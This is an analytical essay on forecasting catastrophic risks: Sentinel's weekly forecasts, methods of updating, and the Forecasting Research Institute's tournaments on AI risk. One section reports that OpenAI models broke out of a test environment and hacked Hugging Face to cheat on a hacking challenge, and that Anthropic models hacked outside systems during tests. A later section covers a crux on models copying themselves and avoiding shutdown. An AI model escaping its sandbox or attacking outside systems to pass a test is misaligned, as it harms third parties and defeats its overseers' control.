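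Nobody knows what the common starting point should be for AI disasters. With an exponent of 1.5, an aggregate of 10% becomes 3.6% if the forecasters started from 50%, stays at 10% if they started from 10%, and rises to 27% if they started from 1%.

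## Sentinel: revising risk forecasts every week

Samotsvety made its ten-year estimates once, while Sentinel publishes new forecasts every week and sometimes revisits earlier ones, so readers can see how a probability changes as news arrives. These changes are hard to interpret because a forecast also changes when time passes, different people answer, or somebody rewords the question.

Sentinel collects millions of news items a week and uses language models to make a first selection. A small team of forecasters discusses the results and gives probabilities for related questions. According to Sentinel's website, the forecasters alert a separate emergency response team when they consider a risk high enough. Each newsletter has a coloured label, and green means the forecasters see no signs of a global catastrophe in the near future.

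A typical forecast reads "14% (5% to 25%)". The first number is the team's aggregate, and the brackets contain the lowest and highest forecasts. A commenter on Sentinel's blog couldn't tell whether the range covered the whole team or only the middle half, and eventually assumed the whole team. As with Samotsvety's six forecasts, the range depends heavily on who takes part.

### The forecasts of 20 April 2026

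In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, and gave access only to large technology and cybersecurity companies. The Bank of England and German banks began examining the risks to the financial system. *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) then published the team's forecasts of cyberattacks over the following year.

| Question, with a deadline of 20 April 2027 | Aggregate | Range |
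|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack or campaign causes over $15 billion in damage | 14% | 5–25% |
| A cyberattack makes the S&P 500 share index close at least 27% lower within ten trading days | 1.6% | 1–3.5% |
| Amount of damage with a 5% chance of a worse outcome | $78 billion | $10–300 billion |

None of these questions requires AI to play a part. An attack by criminals using ordinary tools would count, so the team's forecast for a $15 billion attack caused by AI can't be higher than 14% and may be much lower.

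The forecasters cited as precedents three computer worms from the early 2000s, Mydoom, Klez and Sobig, which spread as email became popular. If these were the only attacks of that size in 25 years, the base rate would be 0.12 a year, and the chance of at least one in the next year would be 1 − e^−0.12, or 11%. The team's forecast of 14% is slightly higher. But all three worms appeared within a few years of each other, so the base rate depends on how far back one counts.

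The third question asked for the 95th percentile of damage. The aggregate answer was $78 billion, which Sempere summarised as a 5% chance of at least that much damage. With the median answer, the figure would have been $100 billion. The gap probably comes from the method of averaging. An aggregate below the median suggests that Sentinel used a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, and that low answers pulled it down. For example, answers of 10, 100 and 300 have a median of 100, an ordinary mean of 137 and a geometric mean of 67.

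The ranges aren't very consistent with each other. Someone who sees a 5% chance of damage above $10 billion should see a smaller chance of damage above $15 billion, but the lowest forecast on the $15 billion question was also 5%. The forecaster who answered 5% on the $10 billion question may have skipped the other question, rounded their answers or made a mistake.

The same issue includes a pair of conditional forecasts that differ largely because of one person. A group of American states has agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states join. The team put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% (0.5% to 7%) if enough states join by November 2028 and the agreement stands, and at 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%) otherwise. Sempere noted that one forecaster had gone from 2.5% to 7%. That 7% is also the top of the first range, which supports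 reading the brackets as the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If five people answered and Sentinel took the geometric mean of their odds, that change alone would raise the aggregate from 1.6% to 2.0%.

### New questions instead of repeated ones

Several pieces of news in the following weeks were relevant to the cyberattack forecast. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was open to the public, performed about as well as Mythos on the British government's tests of hacking skills. However, Sentinel doesn't appear to have repeated the $15 billion question. In later issues, Sentinel (2026) mostly asked who would have access to powerful models and what governments would do about them. The last row below comes from Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026).

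| Date in 2026 | Question | Aggregate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Anthropic releases a model to the public before 2027 that beats Mythos Preview on most agentic and coding benchmarks | 73% | 51–90% |
| 4 May | OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.5 before 2027 because of its use in cyberattacks | 7% | 5–8% |
| 11 May | The US government regulates the release of all new frontier models by 3 November | 32% | 27–40% |
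| 18 May | The US and China announce an agreement on AI with mutual expectations before 2027 | 21% | 15–35% |
| Late June | A model scoring above 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, is available worldwide without US export controls before 2027 | 65% | 59–70% |

The June question is similar to the April one, but it accepts a model from any company, uses a different measure of ability and adds a condition about export controls. The drop from 73% to 65% therefore doesn't show that the team had become less confident.

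### The containment failures of July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the models a hacking challenge, and that they broke out of the test environment because they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked outside systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), both companies had relaxed the models' safeguards for testing, and experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

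How much this news should change a forecast depends on how surprising it was. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "unlike anything we've seen before". But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier tests and expert assessments had already shown that such models could do this. The article separately treats it as very important that the models chose to commit what would be a serious crime merely to cheat on a test.

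Bayes' rule quantifies the disagreement. A forecaster multiplies the odds of a disaster by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the news would be if the disaster were coming than if it weren't. If a forecaster starts at 14% and uses a ratio of 1.2 because they expected the news anyway, their forecast rises to 16%. With a ratio of 3, it rises to 33%.

In *Why Hugging Face worries me*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot" (Clark, 2026). He gave no probability, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 30% to 50%. Sentinel doesn't appear to have published forecasts for the same AI question from before and after the disclosures, so its readers can't measure any change in its forecasts either.

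### How to read a change

Sentinel has revisited some other questions. The first four pairs of forecasts below come from an update it posted in summer 2025, and the last pair comes from its issues of 13 and 27 April 2026. The final column shows roughly what the later forecast would have been if the underlying risk had stayed constant and nothing had happened in the meantime.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | If only time had passed |
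|---|---|---|---|
| Famine in any part of Gaza by the end of 2025 | 18% (March) | 41% (August) | 10% |
| Israel and Hamas still fighting at the end of 2025 | 64% (July) | 62% (August) | 69% |
| A ceasefire between them begins within 30 days and lasts a week | 44% (July) | 17% (August) | 44% |
| Meta has the most capable AI at the end of 2025 | At most 11% (March) | 8% (August) | – |
| The US is still blockading Iran's ports on 1 June 2026 | 28% (13 April) | 53% (27 April) | 40% |

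With a fixed deadline, the time in which the event can happen keeps shrinking. If the risk is constant and the forecast for the whole period is P, the forecast with a fraction f of the period left is:

1 − (1 − P)^f

If the forecasters' estimate of the monthly risk stayed the same, Sentinel's 14% forecast would fall to 1 − 0.86^0.5, or 7.3%, after six months without the event, and to 3.7% after nine. A fall to 7.3% by October 2026 would therefore not mean that the forecasters had become less worried. If they still said 14% in October, they would have doubled their estimate of the monthly risk, which is equivalent to a full-year forecast of 26%.

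The same calculation applies to the July disclosures. By 20 July, a quarter of the forecast's year had passed, so the forecast should have fallen from 14% to 10.7% without any news. A forecaster who repeated 14% after OpenAI's announcement would have raised the implied monthly risk by a third.

The passage of time alone should have roughly halved the famine forecast, but the forecast more than doubled. If the risk is spread evenly over the months each forecast covered, the estimated monthly risk rose about fivefold. When a question asks whether something will continue, the passage of time raises the forecast instead. Each week that the blockade lasted left fewer weeks in which it could end, which accounts for about half of the rise from 28% to 53%. (The later question asked whether the blockade would end before June, so 53% is 100% minus the team's answer.) The forecast for continued fighting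 in Gaza fell by two points when time alone should have raised it by five, so the forecasters had become more hopeful than the two-point drop suggests.

The ceasefire question has a rolling deadline, because each forecast covers the 30 days after it is made. The probability doesn't fall just because time passes, so the drop from 44% to 17% reflects a real change of view. But a rolling forecast can hide how risk accumulates. If a team forecasts "14% within the next year" every April for five years, its forecast stays the same, but the chance of at least one attack over those five years is 53%.

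Changes in the team can also move the aggregate. In late June 2026, Sentinel gave a 14% chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year, with individual forecasts from 3% to 75%. If the 14% was the geometric mean of odds from five forecasters, and the one at 75% was on holiday the next week, the aggregate would fall to about 7% even if the other four kept their forecasts the same.

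Small differences in wording can decide how a question resolves. On 24 June, more than 60 ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz, over half of the pre-war daily average. Sentinel's question from the week before did not resolve Yes, because it required a seven-day average above 52 ships. The Meta forecasts are also difficult to compare, because in March Sentinel included Meta in an "other" category with a combined chance of 11%. Meta's 8% in August could therefore be a rise or a fall.

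Some apparent changes in the forecasts are errors. On 13 April 2026, Sempere corrected the team's median date for superintelligence from 2039 to 2031. Anyone comparing the wrong date with the next forecast would have thought the team now expected superintelligence eight years earlier. That week's newsletter and its podcast summary also give different forecasts, 48% and 65%, for the same question on Israeli airstrikes.

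### A test for excessive revision

A forecaster who revises every week may be following the evidence or reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a way to tell the two apart over many forecasts. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster:

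expected total squared movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

This is because rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision. If they expected to be at 20% next week, they should already say 20%. Let p be this week's forecast and q next week's, so that q must average p. The average squared movement is the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² this week and q − q² next week, so its average fall is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). Since q averages p, this is also the average of q² minus p².

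A 14% forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.1204. The uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the total squared movement should average 0.1204 over the life of the question. For a forecaster who makes no revisions until the outcome is known, the final change is 0.86 with a probability of 14% and 0.14 with a probability of 86%:

0.14 × 0.86² + 0.86 × 0.14² = 0.1204

If the team swings between 10% and 18% every week, each swing adds 0.08², or 0.0064, so 19 swings exceed the expected movement for the entire question. The Samotsvety member who wavered between 0.2% and 20% would exceed the expected movement in far fewer swings, because each adds 0.039 and the expected total for an initial forecast of 10% is only 0.09.

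One question isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster revises too much. On the $15 billion question, a rational forecaster who lowered the forecast slightly each week through a quiet year would have a total movement of less than 0.0005, far below 0.1204. If an attack came without warning, the final jump alone would add at least 0.74. A rational forecaster's total movement should match the expected amount only on average over many questions, and the rare disasters contribute most of that average.

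The test can be useful before a question resolves, which makes it attractive for extinction and other events that nobody can score. Suppose a forecast goes from 14% to 20%, 12%, 19% and back to 14%. The squared movements add up to 0.0174, but the uncertainty is the same as at the start. If the same person does this on dozens of unrelated questions, they are probably reacting to noise. Passing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is accurate, because someone who puts an extinction risk at 14% every week will keep passing unless extinction occurs, whatever the true risk is.

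The table of revisited forecasts contains three comparable pairs with fixed deadlines, on famine, fighting and the blockade. All three moved towards 50%, so the forecasters became less certain. Their squared movements add up to 0.116, while uncertainty rose by 0.147 instead of falling. Three pairs don't show a habit, because a rational forecaster will sometimes have such a run and Sentinel chose which questions to revisit. The test doesn't apply to the rolling ceasefire forecasts, because each covers a different 30-day period.

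Augenblick and Rabin conclude that rational people rarely make large, frequent changes to their beliefs while remaining uncertain, and rarely become very confident without changing their beliefs much. They also connect movement and uncertainty reduction to four common psychological biases. Overreacting to news produces too much movement relative to the reduction in uncertainty, and underreacting produces too little.

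Whether a team is more likely to revise too much or too little depends on how strong the new evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most weeks bring only weak evidence about a global catastrophe, so a team that must publish every Monday could easily revise too much. It might revise too little after an event like the July disclosures, if they really were strong evidence.

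Frequent revision can still be a sign of skill. In a separate study of the American forecasting tournament, Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to stick to their first answer or make rare, large changes. But revising more often may not make a forecaster more accurate, since good first forecasts need only small corrections, and people who follow the news closely have more reasons to make them.

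### Sentinel's record

Sentinel doesn't appear to have published an overall score for its forecasts, but it sometimes mentions an old forecast once the outcome is known, as in these four cases.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán loses Hungary's 2026 election | 56% | Yes | 0.194 |
| John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, is convicted | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
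| Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote an AI safety law, loses his congressional primary | 66% | Yes | 0.116 |
| An Israel–Hamas ceasefire begins within 30 days in summer 2025 | 44% | No | 0.194 |

The four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.128, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. All four were on the right side of 50%, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would manage only 19% of the time. The team may have been lucky, or it may mention its successes more often than its failures. The UN-backed body that judges famines confirmed one in part of Gaza later in August 2025, after Sentinel had put the chance at 41%. Including that forecast worsens the average score to 0.172.

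A forecast about Ebola also seems to have missed. On 25 May 2026, the team's 90% interval for suspected deaths by the end of June was 870 to 18,000. The late June newsletter reported 360 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the outbreak, without mentioning the earlier interval. That figure is probably an undercount because testing was limited, and it may exclude some suspected deaths.

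These results provide little evidence of Sentinel's skill at forecasting AI disasters, because most concern politics and the longest gap between forecast and outcome in the table is about eight months. A fairer record would include every question the team has asked, with the date, the wording and each person's forecast, so that outsiders could score the failures as well as the successes. The $15 billion question will add one result when it closes on 20 April 2027.

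## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up: whether argument changes forecasts

Sentinel's forecasters change their probabilities when news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, tested whether argument also changes forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who spent June to October 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The experts worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Hadshar's write-up of the AI results swaps the two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

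The tournament had 172 questions and four stages, in which participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

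| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, so the AI experts' medians have a large sampling error, as Samotsvety's did. They also disagreed, with the middle half of their forecasts of extinction by 2100 running from 0.25% to 12%.

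In relative terms, the two groups differed most about the near future. The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', but their median for 2100 was less than six times as high. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or of 100 new researchers. So the superforecasters thought AI risk deserved more attention than it was getting, even though their forecasts were low.

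### Four months of discussion

Participants argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Those who expected little risk argued that people in remote places would be hard to reach and that humans would probably defend themselves. Others replied that a hostile system might need to succeed only once, and that it could use methods such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

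Neither side changed the other's forecasts much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will score their forecasts for decades. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. However, someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2030 and extreme ones for 2100.

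The groups might also have disagreed mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. Respondents to a survey after the tournament estimated the chance of extinction if powerful AI, defined in two ways, arrived by 2070. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly. Transformative AI meant that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year.

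| Extinction question | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

With no condition, the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters'. In the last row it was less than twice as high, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about timing. But the conditional questions, as Hadshar quotes them, were about human extinction from any cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters had put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, the same as their conditional answer, so some of the apparent rise from 0.225% could come from the broader question.

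### Reciprocal scoring

The institute could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. On questions with deadlines after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Someone who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 20% could still score almost perfectly by predicting 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

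In theory, the method also rewards people for thinking hard about the question itself. If careful forecasters tend to get closer to the truth, and nobody has a better way to predict their answers, a forecaster's best strategy is to work out the answer independently. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the paper that introduced the method depends on both assumptions.

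Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works. When researchers used it for forecasts about the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring. Hadshar also cites evidence that people who do well at it tend to be more accurate on short-term questions. No one has shown this for forecasts decades ahead. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which recommends the method, accepts that the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

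Its main weakness is that it rewards guessing the consensus, even when the consensus is wrong. Suppose a group of experts have all read the same misleading study and put a risk at 2%, when the full evidence supports 10%. A participant who has spotted the mistake will get the best score by predicting 2%. The problem could grow if the institute repeated the tournament, because the medians are now public. Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants to start from those medians and make only small adjustments. The forecasts would then move closer together, which could look like growing agreement about the evidence.

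In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares each group's median forecast for 2100 with the median of its top fifth by reciprocal score.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
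| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth consisted of 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have already known each other's opinions.

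People also tend to assume that others think as they do. A worried expert who assumes this will predict the superforecasters' answers badly, while an expert who shares their doubts will predict them well without any special skill. This could explain why the best-scoring experts gave such low forecasts, but not why the best-scoring superforecasters gave extinction forecasts well below their own group's median.

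### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer format can change forecasts more than months of argument. In experiments on tiny risks, asking people for "1 in X" instead of a percentage changed their estimates by orders of magnitude.

Small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1%, the lowest whole number above zero, without meaning that it would happen once in a hundred cases. If asked to complete "1 in ...", the same person can write a thousand or a million as easily as a hundred, but that answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

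The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. One misplaced zero changes such a forecast by a factor of ten, which is more than the ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts for 2100. Answer format makes comparisons with other surveys unreliable, but it can't explain the disagreement within the XPT if both groups used the same format.

### The first accuracy check

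By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within the range of chance, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

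The AI questions were an exception. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
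| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect rapid progress in language models. If they were independent, Bayes' rule would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the two groups' probabilities. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1. Even the lower ratio is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they were right about the danger.

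On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

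Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than their individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

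The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of any long-term risk. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

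### Twenty-two people look for what would change their minds

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. So in April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

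The follow-up study included 11 sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group was 11 AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had suggested many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated on an online forum and had regular video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

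The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below one million people or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

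The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, which overstates the change. In log-odds, the sceptics moved 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting point, and the concerned group moved 5% of the way towards the sceptics'. Four sceptics lowered their forecasts, moving further from the concerned group.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in AI were signing public statements. Much of the small convergence therefore came from news during the project rather than from the sceptics' arguments.

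The sceptics' lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million by the end, so at least one person had raised theirs a thousandfold. That change barely affects the median. Another sceptic's forecast rose only because they corrected a typo in the original.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the groups' disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The groups therefore differed on whether survival or extinction was the outcome that needed explaining.

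Another reader thought that if a long argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably weak. That is a reasonable warning to the concerned group, but those records come from short-term questions, and the superforecasters had no special record on AI.

Such projects often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers in other fields who had worked with their opponents. In about 34% of the answers, researchers reported a change of belief, in 24% they reported none, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Those researchers could run experiments together, while the AI groups had to argue about an event that may be decades away.

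### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly about events before 2030. They turned the 33 most promising into forecast questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each. They also developed four questions in more depth.

For each crux, participants gave the probability c that the event would happen and the probability p₁ of an existential catastrophe if it did. They had already given p, their current forecast of a catastrophe. The researchers then calculated p₀, the forecast if the event didn't happen, from:

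p = c p₁ + (1 − c) p₀

As with Sentinel's revisions, the expected change in a rational forecast is zero, so the researchers needed another measure of how informative the answer would be. They used the expected fall in uncertainty, which they call the value of information:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln (1 − p)

value of information = H(p) − [c H(p₁) + (1 − c) H(p₀)]

H(p) is the logarithmic score that a forecaster expects to receive, with the sign reversed. It is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. (The researchers used logarithms to base 10, which changes the units but not the comparisons.)

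In their example, a participant called Alice puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her forecast to 28%. If they don't, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.500 now and would average 0.490 after she learned the answer, a fall of about 2%. Learning for certain whether a catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty, so Alice's crux is about 2% as informative as that. This made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

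The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who forecasts 0.1% can't coherently assign more than a 10% chance to later raising that forecast to 1% or higher, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future forecasts above 0.1%.

Each group's most informative question before 2030 was about whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their estimate of existential catastrophe had halved. Such a change could be strong evidence if the forecasters or researchers had learned something new. But participants can't tell from the question what that new information would be, and a whole community could change its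 mind for bad reasons.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in both groups would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. Other events would change forecasts a lot but seemed unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3%. If most people who had studied the matter carefully agreed on a theoretical solution for keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, the concerned group's median would fall to 2%, but the sceptics' median would not change.

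### The best crux

The researchers also calculated how much each crux would reduce the disagreement between every possible pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The crux that would reduce it most for 49 of the 121 pairs was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

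The pair in the middle of the ranking was a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Existential catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

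The researchers combined the two forecasts in the first row using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or 5.35%. They appear to have taken the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to the gap in points.

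Almost all of this convergence comes from Yael, since Blake's forecast hardly moves whether or not the abilities appear. Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average. The calculation shows a fall in Yael's forecast only because it uses 22.2% for the chance of the discovery instead of Yael's own 31.5%. Resolving the crux would therefore bring the two closer mainly if the sceptics were right that such abilities are unlikely to appear. If the abilities did appear, the gap in percentage points would widen.

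The same effect can make a crux divisive. A concerned participant called Riley, who forecast 30%, would go down to 15% if the named researchers halved their estimates and up to 33.8% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates and Claire thought there was a 1% chance, which combine to about 5%. Riley would therefore probably become more worried, and the expected gap between the two forecasts grows from 30 to nearly 33 percentage points.

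Nearly all the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have announced that any has resolved. Some could still resolve Yes before then. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but that doesn't by itself show the three abilities in the best crux. That crux's wording may also cause a dispute. In a discussion of the institute's study, a reader asked whether avoiding deactivation could mean starting new copies when one was switched off, or required breaking into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. One sceptic in the study thought that a model might pass with a very weak form of each ability.

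The institute continued to look for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 questions. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the adversarial collaboration, presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits.

### Agreement over a thousand years

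The two groups agreed more about AI than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

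They mostly disagreed about how quickly these things would happen. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of others.

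The severity of the outcome explains less of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an outcome many people could survive, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### Do the numbers have any foundation?

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the best-run exercise of its kind but argue that governments should not base policy on its results. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: counting similar past cases, calculating from a theory of how the world works, or pointing to a record of good judgement.

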